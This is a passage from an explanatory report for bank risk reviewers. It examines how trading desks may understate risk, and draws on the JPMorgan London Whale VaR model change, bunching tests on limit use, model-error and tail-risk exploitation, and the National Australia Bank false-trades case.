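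The absence of tighter models may be the more useful finding for a reviewer. A bank can save capital by keeping an outdated model, and a review triggered only by proposed changes will never examine that model. The reviewer should therefore also ask for a list of each model's known weaknesses, with the date the bank found each one and its estimate of how fixing it would change VaR.

### Evidence from loan-risk models

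Banks also use internal models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default. Researchers can compare these estimates more cleanly, because several banks often lend to the same company. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that US banks with less capital gave lower estimates than other banks for the same shared loans. Their estimates also explained less of the interest rates charged on the loans, which suggests that they contained less information about risk. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied German loan records from the period when banks there began using such models to set capital. They found that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more where they gained more from it. Mariathasan and colleagues cite a study by Niepmann and Stebunovs, who found that European banks also lowered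 their projected loan losses by changing models between the 2014 and 2016 stress tests. Loan models forecast defaults over a year or more, while trading models forecast losses over days, so the size of the bias may differ. But these studies make it less likely that the link between low capital and low risk estimates was peculiar to trading books in 2008.

### JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office in early 2012

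Public filings rarely show why a bank changed its model. JPMorgan's case is an exception because two investigations with access to emails and internal records published reports in 2013. The bank's Management Task Force published its report in January, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* in March.

The bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested about $350 billion of surplus deposits. A small team there ran the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, a collection of credit default swaps, which work like insurance against borrowers failing to repay. One trader, Bruno Iksil, became known as the London Whale for the size of the positions. In late 2011 management told the CIO to reduce the capital its positions required. Closing them would have been expensive, so the traders added new positions that they hoped would offset the old ones. According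 to the Senate report, the portfolio's net face value grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012.

In January this growth pushed the CIO over its $95 million VaR limit and, for four days, the whole bank over its $125 million limit. The bank raised the bank-wide limit to $140 million until the end of the month. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) acknowledges that management granted a temporary increase because it expected a new model to produce a lower VaR. The Senate report quotes an internal forecast that the model would cut the CIO's VaR by 44%, to $57 million.

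The new model took effect on January 30. It appeared to cut VaR in half immediately, according to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* (Metrick, 2019). The Senate report puts the CIO's VaR for January 27 at $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new one. Limit use therefore dropped from 139% to 69% without the traders selling anything.

The CIO had already started work on the new model in 2011, and its staff believed the old one overstated risk. But the analyst who built the new model reported to the head of the trading team and had never built a VaR model before. The Task Force found that CIO staff pressed the bank's model reviewers to hurry, and that this may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook operational flaws. The reviewers approved a model that ran on a series of spreadsheets, which staff updated by copying and pasting.

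One of the spreadsheets contained a formula error, which Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) presents as an example of a very common kind. To measure how much a rate had moved, the spreadsheet was supposed to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which is twice the average. The error therefore halved every move it affected. For example, a rise from 1.0% to 1.1% was calculated as a move of 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The Task Force could not establish when the error entered the spreadsheet or whether it affected every instrument, so it is impossible to tell how much of the drop in VaR came from the error and how much from the design of the new model.

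In April the bank published an average CIO VaR of $67 million for the first quarter. In May it went back to the old model and restated the average as $129 million, as GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* reports.

### The other limits and the prices

The CIO's other risk measures had moved in the opposite direction. One limit capped the loss from a tiny rise in credit spreads, the extra interest that markets demand from risky borrowers. By April, the CIO was over that limit by more than 1,000%. Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of CIO limits and warning levels from January to April. In several cases, staff argued that the limit was badly designed. Around the start of March, another bank model estimated that the portfolio might lose about $6.3 billion in an extreme year. The CIO's chief risk manager dismissed its results as garbage.

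Trading stopped only after the CIO breached yet another limit, on its loss if credit spreads widened by 10%. Metrick recounts that the head of the CIO learned of this breach on March 23, a day after it happened, and immediately ordered trading to stop.

By then the traders were also understating losses they had already made. Dealers quote one price at which they will buy a credit derivative and another at which they will sell it, and the CIO had normally valued its positions halfway between the two. In late January its traders began choosing prices nearer the favourable end of the range. One of them kept a spreadsheet of the difference between the reported values and the midpoint values. On March 16 the portfolio's loss for the year was $161 million at the reported prices and $593 million at the midpoints. The bank's valuation controllers had accepted prices that fell within the dealers'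 range. In July the bank cut its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million after its investigation found evidence that the traders had not valued the positions in good faith.

Under the old model, the CIO would have remained well over its limit at the end of January, and management would have had to either stop the February and March purchases or openly approve them. A correct VaR would not have predicted the portfolio's loss, which reached about $6.2 billion by the end of 2012. Even the restated average VaR of $129 million is about a fiftieth of that loss, which built up over months in positions too large to sell quickly.

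### What was intended and what was careless

The two reports need to be used as evidence with some care. A senior JPMorgan executive led the Task Force, and Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, notes that it reached the same view of chief executive Jamie Dimon's responsibility as Dimon already had. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), which announced the Task Force's report, says that regulators may see the facts differently. The Senate report was independent of the bank and suggests that the company and its management acted in bad faith or worse. The economist Jan Kregel, whose reading the Levy Institute (2024) summarises, thinks it more likely that the bank had become too large and complex for management to know what was happening in the portfolio.

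The people involved deliberately rushed the new model, knowing that the CIO was over its limit and expecting the model to fix that. This does not show that they thought the new figure was wrong, because they could sincerely have believed that the old model overstated risk and still have wanted to replace it quickly.

The formula error looks careless, since neither investigation found that anyone had made it deliberately. It lasted for months, probably in part because it lowered VaR by roughly as much as everyone expected. If it had doubled VaR instead, the traders would have looked for the cause the same day. Reviewers should therefore check a welcome result at least as carefully as an unwelcome one.

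Staff knew about the breaches of the other limits and chose to let them continue. Some of those limits may well have been out of date, but staff should have said so before the portfolio breached them.

The evidence of intent is strongest for the valuations, because a trader who records the gap between the reported price and the midpoint knows that the gap exists. Kregel's explanation can account for what senior managers failed to understand, but not for the spreadsheet that recorded the gap. In 2013 JPMorgan paid about $920 million to US and British regulators and admitted breaking US securities law. US prosecutors charged two of Iksil's former colleagues over the valuations, but dropped the case in 2017 because they no longer believed they could rely on Iksil's testimony, so no jury ruled on intent.

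### Questions to ask about a model change

A reviewer should first find out who asked for the change and whom the model's builder works for. A request from independent risk staff is reassuring if they gave a written reason before there was any pressure on the limit. At the CIO, the unit that was over its limit asked for the model, built it and pressed for its approval. A trading desk may be the first to notice a real flaw, so its request deserves an answer, but someone outside the desk should set the timetable.

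The reviewer should then check how much of its limit the desk was using on the day of the request and on the day of approval. A desk well below its limit gains little from a lower risk figure, but the CIO was at 139% of its limit. For a bank's capital model, the reviewer should instead compare the bank's equity at the start of the quarter with its usual level.

A lower risk figure after a model change is weaker evidence than it seems that the bank made the change for convenience. Of the disclosed changes, 60% lowered required capital. Suppose that honest corrections lower the figure half the time and that changes made for convenience always do. Then one change in five would have been made for convenience, and two-thirds of the reductions would still be honest. The honest share may be higher, because most banks' VaRs are too high in ordinary years and a real correction should often lower them.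 A reduction becomes suspicious when the bank makes it just as it nears the limit, or when it has not made known fixes that would raise the figure.

The reviewer also needs to see how a model change affects the portfolio it applies to, not only the whole bank. In 2013 JPMorgan moved the same credit positions to another model, at least the fourth since January 2012, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss*. The bank gave a sensible reason, consistency with similar products elsewhere, and described the effect on average VaR as insignificant. But that average covered a much larger set of trading positions, in which a big change to one portfolio could go unnoticed.

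Finally, the reviewer should ask whether the old model kept running alongside the new one. When both models run on the same positions, any difference between their figures comes from the model, and the bank can explain how much is due to the method, the data and the coding. Anyone who recalculated a single rate change by hand would have found the CIO's formula error. The bank can also test both models against past losses. The CIO's VaR used a 95% level, so losses should have exceeded it on 1 day in 20. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, losses would exceed a VaR half the correct size on about 1 day in 5, or 12 days in 60 instead of 3. A 10% understatement would take years to detect this way, so for changes of that size the reviewer has to rely on the bank's explanation of the difference.

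While the two models run together, the old model's figure can still count against the limit. When the new model takes over, the bank can cut the limit by the same percentage as the new model cuts the figure. If a new model cuts VaR from $132 million to $66 million, a limit of $95 million becomes $47.5 million, and the desk is over its limit by the same percentage as before. Management can still let the desk take more risk if it thinks the old model was too strict, but it then has to raise the limit openly.

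## Testing whether desks crowd just under their limits

JPMorgan's new model cut the Chief Investment Office's limit use from 139% to 69%. People who suspect desks of managing their figures usually picture something subtler, where a desk lets its VaR climb to 98% or 99% of the limit and then finds a way to hold it there. If many desks did this, their limit use would pile up just below 100%. Economists call this bunching and have a standard test for it.

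### How the test works

The analyst sorts each desk's daily limit use into narrow bins and counts the days in each. The analyst then fits a smooth curve to the bins well away from the limit and extends it across the bins near the limit. The curve estimates how many days each bin would contain if reaching 100% made no difference. Bunching means more days than the curve predicts just below the limit and fewer just above it.

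In this invented example, the analyst fits the curve without the four bins between 90% and 110%:

| Limit use | Days predicted by the curve | Days observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–85% | 160 | 163 | +3 |
| 85–90% | 128 | 127 | −1 |
| 90–95% | 102 | 110 | +8 |
| 95–100% | 82 | 131 | +49 |
| 100–105% | 66 | 17 | −49 |
| 105–110% | 52 | 44 | −8 |
| 110–115% | 42 | 42 | 0 |

There are 57 extra days just below the limit and 57 missing days just above it, as if desks had moved 57 daily figures from one side to the other. The excess of 49 days in the 95–100% bin would be strong evidence of crowding if the days were independent, because chance would then typically shift the count by only about 9. But a desk at 97% on Monday will probably be near 97% on Tuesday. Three desks that each spent a month there could account for the whole excess, so the analyst should also count how many desks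 contribute to it.

Even if many desks crowd just under their limits, that doesn't show that any of them misreported. A desk that wants more risk than its limit allows will stop just short of the limit while reporting honestly.

Bunching is also often less sharp than in the table. Much of the method comes from research on taxes, where a notch is an income at which the whole tax bill jumps. *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, a working paper by Kleven and Waseem, found large, sharp bunching by self-employed people below every notch, and less by wage earners. But *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2022) points out that real bunching is usually spread out around the threshold, which makes it hard to tell from an ordinary bend in the curve.

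VaR readings are likely to be especially spread out, because market volatility can change VaR overnight. Suppose these changes have a standard deviation of 10% of the desk's VaR. A desk that wants no more than a 1% chance of being over the limit the next day has to keep its VaR to about 81% of the limit. Desks that want to use as much of their limit as they safely can might therefore produce a broad hump around 80% and nothing unusual at 99%.

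### What the US data show

The best evidence comes from confidential reports that large banks file under the Volcker rule. The rule, part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, bars US banks from most trading for their own profit. To check compliance, supervisors collect each desk's VaR, limits, positions and profits for every trading day.

In *Cross-Asset Limit Allocation of Trading Desks*, Bräuning, Du and Stein (2026) use these reports to study 1,114 market-making desks, which buy from and sell to clients, at 16 banks from 2016 to 2023. The median desk uses about 25% of its VaR limit, and nine desks in ten use less than half in a typical month. Usage exceeds two-thirds of the limit in a little over 5% of desk-months (one desk observed for one month), so no more than that share could be just under the limit.

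The government bond desks that Li and colleagues studied look similar. They used 30% of their limits on average, and between 16% and 40% on half of all desk-days.

In these findings, most desks report VaR far below their limits, contrary to the common belief that they sit just under them. Most therefore have little reason to understate their VaR. However, neither study included a formal bunching test, and Bräuning and colleagues do not report how many desk-months fall between 90% and 100% of the limit, so their findings do not rule out a small cluster in that range.

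A regression by Li and colleagues implies that when a desk's limit use doubles, for example from 30% to 60%, its net position a week later is about 6% lower than it would otherwise have been. The net position is the gap between what the desk owns and what it has sold short, here including derivatives. A desk that would otherwise have ended the week at $5 billion would have about $300 million less. The paper reports that the change in net position is almost 10% lower, but the regression uses logarithms, so its coefficient of 0.091 implies a reduction of about 6% for an exact doubling.

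Desks' positions shrink when a limit is tight. Positions are measured separately from VaR, and shading the model would lower only VaR, so misreporting alone can't explain the result. A desk could still shade its model while also cutting its positions.

An unusually large position also tends to shrink as clients buy the bonds, whether or not a limit is close. To separate this from the effect of limits, Li and colleagues used changes in limits at the same bank's other desks, which tend to move with the limits on its government bond desks but don't depend on conditions in the government bond market. With this method, the estimated effect on securities positions over a week was more than four times as large. The effect also held when they compared desks at the same bank on the same day, so the bank's overall condition cannot explain it.

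Volatility surged as the pandemic spread in March 2020, and VaR rose with it. On March 13, limit use at the government bond desks ranged from 15% to 108%. The desks with high limit use then cut their positions by more than the others and sold more bonds to the Federal Reserve, which had begun emergency purchases. They also accepted slightly lower prices, especially on bonds with more than ten years to maturity, which add the most to VaR. Traders who could manipulate the VaR figure would have had less reason to sell at lower prices to reduce it.

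Anderson, McArthur and Wang (2023), in *Internal Risk Limits of Dealers and Corporate Bond Market Making*, found that corporate bond desks also came closer to their limits that month. Their banks raised the limits, but by less than risk had increased.

### What low limit use can hide

Low limit use is reassuring only if the VaR and the limit are both sound and the risk at the time of measurement is typical of the day.

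The bunching test can detect small adjustments made near the limit, but not a model change that moves a desk far below it, such as one that halves the desk's VaR. The Chief Investment Office, at 69% of its limit, would have looked like an active desk with room to spare. The test also cannot detect risk that VaR leaves out, including the risk in positions chosen because VaR doesn't capture it.

The banks report limit use at the end of the day. Bräuning and colleagues found that desks make most of their profit on positions opened the same day, mainly from the gap between buying and selling prices and from commissions. A desk could therefore exceed its limit in the middle of the day, earn most of its income then, and report using only 25% of it at the close. These studies don't show that desks do this, but they could not have detected it from end-of-day data. Monthly averages are even less informative.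 A desk that uses 25% of its limit on twenty days and 99% on one averages less than 29% for the month.

Limits can also change. At the government bond desks, Li and colleagues found increases on 0.29% of days and cuts on 0.24%, or about 0.7 increases and 0.6 cuts per desk in a year of 250 trading days. In the larger sample, limits rose in 7.9% of desk-months and fell in 8.0%, or roughly one increase and one cut per desk each year. Some of these changes are not decisions about risk. Bräuning and Stein (2024) found in *The Effect of Primary Dealer Constraints on Intermediation in the Treasury Market* that many of the largest surprise changes in limits came from foreign holidays, when a bank's desk abroad was closed.

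One limit increase a year could prevent a pile-up just under the limit if it comes when the desk needs it. Barbiero, Bräuning and colleagues (2024), in *Dealer Risk Limits and Currency Returns*, studied 167 currency desks at 11 banks and found that increases tend to follow higher limit use over the previous twenty trading days. Limits that have recently gone up also tend to come down again, as they would if banks granted temporary increases. In March 2020, the chance that a government bond desk's limit would rise on a given day was 3%, about ten times the usual rate. At that rate, there would be two increases for every three desks in a month.

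A limit increase may be proper, since a desk with more client business needs more room, but it still distorts the test. If a desk has a VaR of $11 million and a limit of $10 million, and management raises the limit to $12 million that afternoon, the report shows 92% instead of 110%. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing each day's VaR by the previous day's limit. A reviewer should do the same and read the reasons for each increase. US rules require banks to keep records of every breach and every temporary or permanent increase, and to have someone independent review the analysis behind an increase.

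Low limit use is also weak evidence of a desk's restraint if the bank sets limits so high that they hardly ever matter. Evidence from Bräuning and colleagues suggests that this doesn't generally explain low use. When other banks closed desks in one market, such as municipal bonds, the remaining banks raised their limits in that market and cut them by about 14% elsewhere. In the markets with lower limits, VaR fell by about 13%, and limit use stayed almost the same. Positions and turnover also fell, so the banks did not simply report a lower VaR for the same business.

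Desks therefore seem to scale their risk to their limits even when they have plenty of room. They may be keeping the safety margin described above, or leaving room for a large client order. Bräuning and Stein similarly warn that limit use does not necessarily show how constrained a bank is, because the bank may aim for a level far from the limit. A desk using 40% of its limit may be under more pressure than it appears. A reviewer can compare the desk's limit use with its own past range as well as with 100%.

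### Comparing reported VaR with an outside estimate

A more direct test is whether a desk's reported VaR falls below an independent estimate of its risk as limit use nears 100%. An honest desk cuts its positions when it reaches the limit, so both figures fall. If the desk understates its VaR instead, the reported figure stops at the limit while the independent estimate keeps rising.

Suppose a desk has a VaR limit of $10 million. On ordinary days it reports a VaR of $6 million, and the outside estimate is also about $6 million. On days when it reports $9.7 million, the outside estimate averages $11.5 million. The ratio of reported to estimated VaR falls from about 1 to 0.84, but only near the limit. That would be hard to explain if the desk's model simply understated risk in general.

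Li and colleagues have already built the outside estimate. They used the recent variability of each desk's profits and losses, along with two market indices, to predict the loss that the desk should exceed on 1 day in 100. The indices, the VIX and the MOVE, track expected volatility in shares and in government bonds. The correlation between this estimate and the desks' reported VaR was 0.55. After allowing for lasting differences between desks, the estimate explained 72% of the variation. They used it to confirm that reported VaR was broadly sensible. They did not report whether the gap between the two figures changes near the limit, and none of the other desk-level studies has made that comparison.

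The test would need some care, because an outside estimate this rough can create a false pattern. Days with high reported limit use will include many on which reported VaR happens to be high compared with the estimate, so if the analyst groups days by reported limit use, an honest desk's ratio tends to rise towards the limit. That could conceal shading. Grouping days by the outside estimate has the opposite effect and could make an honest desk appear to be shading.

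One solution is to group the days by a third measure, such as DV01, the amount a desk would lose if interest rates moved by a hundredth of a percentage point. Eleven of the 18 government bond desks also have a DV01 limit. Another solution is to look at days when the bank cut limits for reasons unrelated to the desk. Such a cut doesn't change the desk's risk, so a sudden drop in reported VaR compared with the estimate would be suspicious.

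A reviewer who has only VaR and daily results can count exceptions instead. Under the bell curve used earlier, a VaR that is 10% too low should produce about 18 exceptions, rather than 10, in 1,000 desk-days with limit use above 90%. But desks are most likely to be near their limits when volatility has just jumped, and a model that is slow to adjust produces extra exceptions then even without shading. The fair comparison is with desks at the same bank that had plenty of room under their limits on the same days.

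### Where bunching does appear

Researchers have found bunching elsewhere in finance, so a weak method alone does not explain its apparent absence among trading desks. One example is in bank size, where the Dodd-Frank Act imposed extra rules on banks above certain levels of total assets. Bank holding companies with more than $50 billion in assets faced tighter capital and liquidity requirements, stress tests and a duty to plan for their own failure, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's blog.

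Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below a threshold grew their assets and loans more slowly than other banks. Slower growth is not in itself crowding, but Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, found that the distribution of bank sizes was distorted around the thresholds. They used the distortion to estimate that the rules cost banks a substantial amount, though well below what banks said.

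A later rule change gives stronger evidence that the thresholds caused the bunching. In 2019, US regulators replaced the single category above $50 billion with four, adding a smaller set of requirements at each step. Siedlarek and Wang (2026) found in *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* that bunching decreased under the new framework.

Hedge funds provide a case closer to misreporting. Bollen and Pool (2009), in *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?*, found far more small monthly gains than small monthly losses. The imbalance was absent in the three months before an audit. It also disappeared when they measured returns over two months instead of one, which suggests that later losses tended to offset the small gains. Bollen and Pool concluded that at least part of the imbalance came from managers temporarily overstating returns.

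Jorion and Schwarz (2014), in *Are hedge fund managers systematically misreporting?*, offer an innocent explanation. Managers usually take a share of gains but not of losses. With a 20% fee, a gain of 1% before fees becomes 0.8%, while a loss of 1% stays the same. Funds that gained between 0% and 1% therefore report between 0% and 0.8%, which makes that range a quarter more crowded than it would be without fees. Jorion and Schwarz found that this effect explains almost the entire imbalance among large, liquid funds that trade shares. They add that mutual funds outside the stock market, whose prices managers cannot manipulate, also show a large jump at zero. The fee explanation is convincing for those share-trading funds, but by itself it doesn't obviously explain why the imbalance vanishes before an audit.

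A similar mechanical effect could mislead someone testing desk limits. If a bank regularly resets each limit to 1.25 times the desk's recent VaR, limit use will cluster around 80% without anyone manipulating the figures. An automatic block on trades that would breach the limit could also leave a gap in the data above 100%.

Trading desks differ from these cases in how much they want to cross the threshold and how well they can control the figure. Most banks want to grow, so a size threshold constrains many of them, and a bank cannot ask its supervisor to raise it. Most market-making desks earn their money from turnover and have little need to use more than a quarter of their limit, and desks that need a higher limit can ask for one.

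Banks can also control their size precisely. *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* describes how banks approaching $10 billion in assets slowed their growth, mainly by taking in fewer new deposits, then grew faster through acquisitions as they crossed the threshold. A hedge fund manager with rarely traded assets has some discretion over their value at the end of the month, when the month's result is nearly known. But a desk at 99% of its VaR limit would breach it if volatility rose by 2% overnight, so staying that close to the limit is a risky way to avoid a breach.

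Bollen and Pool's follow-up tests are still useful for the few desks that operate near their limits. If such a desk's VaR repeatedly falls just before the close and rises again the next morning, or if the pattern stops while auditors are checking the desk, the reviewer learns more than they could from the number of VaR readings just under the limit.

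## Finding risk that the limit's measure misses

Traders usually know how the bank's model will measure the positions they choose, but counting exceptions and comparing limit use both take those positions as given. A desk can therefore use a quarter of its VaR limit, as many do, and still carry far more risk than its VaR measures.

### Trading on the model's errors

A VaR model uses past prices to estimate how much each instrument moves and how closely the instruments move together. Ju and Pearson (1998), in *Using Value-at-Risk to Control Risk Taking*, point out that a trader often knows where these estimates are wrong. The trader can then pick a portfolio whose true VaR is above the estimate, and so take more risk than the limit is meant to allow.

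Suppose two currencies each move by about 0.6% a day, and their correlation over the past year was 0.9. Their central banks have started to move interest rates in different directions, and a trader correctly judges that the correlation is now 0.8. The trader buys one currency and sells the same amount of the other. The bank's model still uses 0.9, so a VaR limit of $10 million allows the trader to hold $1.6 billion on each side. At a correlation of 0.8, the true VaR of that position is $14.1 million.

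A limit on net currency exposure would not restrain this trade, because the two sides cancel out. Gross exposure, which adds the two sides together, is $3.2 billion, whereas a desk betting on one currency under the same VaR limit could hold only about $715 million. A reviewer who sees gross positions beside net ones can tell that the low VaR depends on a single correlation, and can recalculate VaR with other values for that correlation. At a correlation of 0.7, VaR would be $17.3 million.

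The bias grows with the number of instruments because the trader has more errors to choose from. Ten instruments have 45 correlations between them, and fifty have 1,225. For a portfolio fixed in advance, chance errors in a year of data typically make a VaR based on volatilities and correlations 4% or 5% too high or too low. But some combination of fifty instruments will almost certainly look much safer than it is. More data reduces the bias by making each error smaller.

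A trader can understate risk without knowing about the model's errors, because a trader who looks for the portfolio with the lowest estimated risk will tend to find one whose risk the model underestimates. Ju and Pearson examined three assumptions about traders' motives and behaviour, including that traders simply use the model's estimates to build their portfolios. Estimated VaR was too low on average in every case, and in some circumstances the bias was very large.

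Standard approximations, separate from Ju and Pearson's own calculations, show how large the two effects can be. With N instruments and T days of data, the reported VaR is about 1 − N/T of the true figure for a trader who only looks for the lowest estimated risk. It is about 1 − √(N/T) for one who knows all the errors. A reported VaR of $10 million then corresponds to these true figures:

| Instruments | Days of data | Trader seeks lowest estimated risk | Trader knows all the errors |
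|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 250 | $10.4 million | $12.5 million |
| 50 | 250 | $12.5 million | $18.1 million |
| 10 | 1,000 | $10.1 million | $11.1 million |
| 50 | 1,000 | $10.5 million | $12.9 million |

The last column is an extreme case, since no trader knows every true volatility and correlation or can buy and sell every instrument freely. More data also helps less in practice, because four-year-old prices may reflect market conditions that no longer hold. Ju and Pearson suggest using the typical size of the bias to correct the estimates, but the right correction depends on what the trader is doing, and with fifty instruments and a year of data it could be 25% or 81%.

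A reviewer can instead test whether the model understates risk more for the desk's portfolios than for random ones. The reviewer builds a few hundred random portfolios from the same instruments and compares the risk the model predicted for each with how much its value moved over the next three months. If markets became more volatile, the random portfolios will also have moved more than predicted. If the predictions were about right for the random portfolios but the desk's own keep moving 20% or 30% more than predicted, the desk is choosing positions whose risk the model understates. This may be accidental, but the desk's limit is too loose either way.

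### Losses too rare for VaR to count

A trader can also exceed the intended risk even when the model is accurate, because a 99% VaR does not measure how bad the worst 1% of outcomes are. Suppose a desk sells an option for $1 million that expires the next day. The option has a 0.8% chance of costing the desk $100 million and otherwise costs nothing. Since the chance of a loss is below 1%, the option's 99% VaR is zero.

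A desk that sells one such option a month collects $12 million a year and has a 91% chance of finishing the year without a loss. Backtesting would reveal no problem in such a year, and the trader might receive several annual bonuses before the first loss.

Expected shortfall does record the risk, because it averages the losses in the worst cases. Leaving the premium aside, the worst 1% of outcomes consists of a 0.8% chance of losing $100 million and a 0.2% chance of losing nothing:

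(0.8 × $100 million + 0.2 × $0) ÷ 1 = $80 million

At the 97.5% level in the current Basel rules, the average covers the worst 2.5% of outcomes, so expected shortfall is $32 million.

VaR can also reveal the option if the bank uses a higher confidence level or calculates VaR across desks. At the 99.5% level, the option's VaR is $100 million instead of zero. If two desks each sell one of these options and the events that trigger the losses are unrelated, each desk reports a 99% VaR of zero. But the chance that at least one of them loses $100 million is about 1.6%, so their combined 99% VaR is $100 million. VaR reveals less when a single option is added to a large portfolio. The example portfolio's VaR would rise from $50 million to about $61 million, a small increase for a possible loss of $100 million.

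Expected shortfall captures a loss only if the model includes it. If a bank simulates losses from one year of prices, there is a 13% chance that a market move with a daily probability of 0.8% does not appear in the data. Expected shortfall would then also be zero. A trader who knows which moves are missing can sell protection against them.

Stress scenarios avoid this problem because they revalue the positions after a chosen market move, however unlikely it is. The breach of such a limit finally stopped the trading at JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office. But a trader can work around a scenario that never changes. If the test is a 10% fall in share prices, the desk can sell options that start to lose money at 12%. This is much harder if the bank revalues the positions for many falls between 5% and 40% and applies the limit to the worst result.

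### A trader who is indifferent to very large losses

*Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2017) proves that, under certain assumptions, neither a VaR limit nor an expected shortfall limit can stop a trader from risking ever larger rare losses, even though expected shortfall takes account of the size of those losses.

The proof's most important assumption is about the trader's preferences. It uses a utility function u(x), which measures how satisfied the trader is with a gain or loss of x. For large losses, u(x) stays above −c|x|^η, where c is a positive constant and η is between 0 and 1, so distress grows more slowly than the loss. If η is one half, a loss 100 times as large is only 10 times as distressing. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described people's preferences in a similar way, but Armstrong and Brigo argue that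 a trader can also have such preferences for rational reasons. As Brigo explains in *The danger of ignoring trader behaviour in risk management*, a trader who has already lost their job and reputation has little reason to care how much more the bank loses.

Their proof uses a trade that nearly always makes a moderate gain and otherwise makes an enormous loss. The trader can make the loss roughly ten times larger and ten times rarer without changing expected shortfall. This lowers the trader's expected distress, because a loss ten times larger is less than ten times as distressing. The proof also assumes that as the worst outcomes become rarer, the price of protection against them rises without limit relative to their probability, so the trader earns more for taking the risk.

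The same kind of trade can be priced in the standard option market that Armstrong and Brigo use as their example. Suppose shares are expected to rise 8% a year with a volatility of 20%, and interest rates are zero. The trader invests no money and has a one-year expected shortfall limit of $50 million at the 99% level. All three of these trades use exactly the full limit, and all three have a VaR of zero:

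| Chance of the large loss | Large loss | Gain in all other cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $102 million | $1.5 million |
| 0.1% | $517 million | $1.9 million |
| 0.01% | $5.2 billion | $2.4 million |

A trader who ignores losses beyond $100 million would prefer the last trade, although it could destroy the bank.

The theorem's stronger conclusion is that the limit does not reduce the highest satisfaction such a trader can reach or approach. That depends on the trader being able to trade any payoff, in any size, at a fixed price. In this example, raising the gain to $10 million by making the loss still rarer would mean promising to pay more than all the wealth in the world, and nobody would buy that promise. So in practice the limit does restrain the trader's gain, but it does little to restrain the size of the loss, which is what the bank cares about.

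The theorem also assumes that the bank applies the limit once, over the whole life of the trade. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) argues that the situation is very different when the bank keeps reapplying the limit. If share prices fall towards the level that triggers the loss, the loss becomes more likely and a daily VaR or expected shortfall rises. The bank then has a chance to close the position, though a sudden crash could still come too quickly for that.

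VaR limits can also backfire for more cautious investors. *Value-at-risk-based risk management* (2001) finds that investors who must manage their VaR often take more risk than those who don't have to, and lose more when losses occur. This is because, like the bank in Danielsson's option trade, they accept larger extreme losses in exchange for smaller moderate ones.

Armstrong and Brigo propose a limit that gives each loss a weight that rises faster than its size, as squaring the losses does. They show that such a limit can restrain even a trader who does not care about losses at all, and that in markets like the one above the weight needs to rise only slightly faster than the loss. The average squared loss is about 5 times higher for the second trade in the table than for the first, and about 53 times higher for the third. A limit on the average squared loss set just high enough to allow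 the first trade would block the other two.

This remedy still needs an estimate of how likely the loss is, and no bank has enough data to estimate a probability of 0.01% a year. A bank may find it easier to cap the loss in any stress scenario, however unlikely the scenario is. A cap of $150 million would also block the second and third trades if the scenarios included a large enough fall in share prices.

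### False trades at National Australia Bank

All these checks rely on the desk's records of its own positions. At National Australia Bank (NAB), four currency-options traders falsified those records. In March 2004, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), an accounting firm commissioned by the bank, published reports on the case.

The traders had bet that the US dollar would recover from its fall in mid-2003 and that volatility would settle. When the market moved against them, they hid their positions instead of closing them. The bank lost A$360 million. Oliver notes in *National Australia Bank* that both reports place most of the loss in the last quarter of 2003.

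According to The Treasurer (2004), the traders entered false trades or rates at about 8 a.m. to change the previous day's profit or loss. Operations staff didn't start checking trades until 9 a.m., so the traders had an hour to correct the rates or reverse the trades.

In October 2003 the traders found an easier method. *Learning lessons from NAB* recounts that junior operations staff stopped checking option trades between the bank's own desks because they misread an email from one of the traders as permission to stop. The traders could then enter an internal trade on their own books with no matching entry on any other desk's. Oliver cites PwC's count of 78 one-sided option trades and 467 false currency trades in 2003. The securities regulator alleged that one fictitious option trade produced a false profit of US$111 million (*NAB 'rogue' currency options trader receives 16-month prison sentence*).

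The desk's VaR did give a warning. In *Australia's largest bank shaken by speculative trading losses*, on the World Socialist Web Site, Skeers (2004) reports a VaR limit of A$3.25 million and 800 limit breaches. The eventual loss was about 110 times that limit. The Treasurer reports that the head of foreign exchange repeatedly signed off VaR breaches. David Bullen, one of the four traders, claimed in an interview quoted by Ansley that risk staff had approved breaches every day since October. Bullen had an interest in spreading the blame, but PwC also found that managers approved breaches and did not take them seriously, according to *NAB publishes report on options losses*.

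NAB's managers ignored the figure and let the desk keep trading above its limit because they believed the figure was wrong. Crikey's *Confusing message from Standard & Poors* lists PwC's findings that the bank had known for three years that the desk's VaR was unreliable, had suspended daily VaR reporting for almost two years, and had not backtested the model. If a bank cannot trust a desk's VaR, it should limit the desk with a cruder measure, such as the gross size of its options positions or its loss in a stress scenario.

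APRA had warned the bank before the worst losses. The Australian House of Representatives' *Review of the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority* (2004) records testimony from APRA's chairman, John Laker, that staff had inspected the bank's market-risk controls in mid-2002. In early 2003 they wrote to the bank's head of risk and copied in the bank's chairman, who did not show the letter to the board. Laker said that the bank had an elaborate structure of controls and committees, but that they failed under pressure.

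NAB director Catherine Walter disputed that PwC's report was independent and, in a letter to the board, questioned how PwC had conducted the investigation (Walter, 2004). APRA used PwC's records of individual trades, so its report does not independently confirm the number of false trades. But Laker said that APRA had formed its own view of the failures in the bank's controls, and those failures are more useful evidence than the number of false trades for someone reviewing another bank.

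### Checking the records themselves

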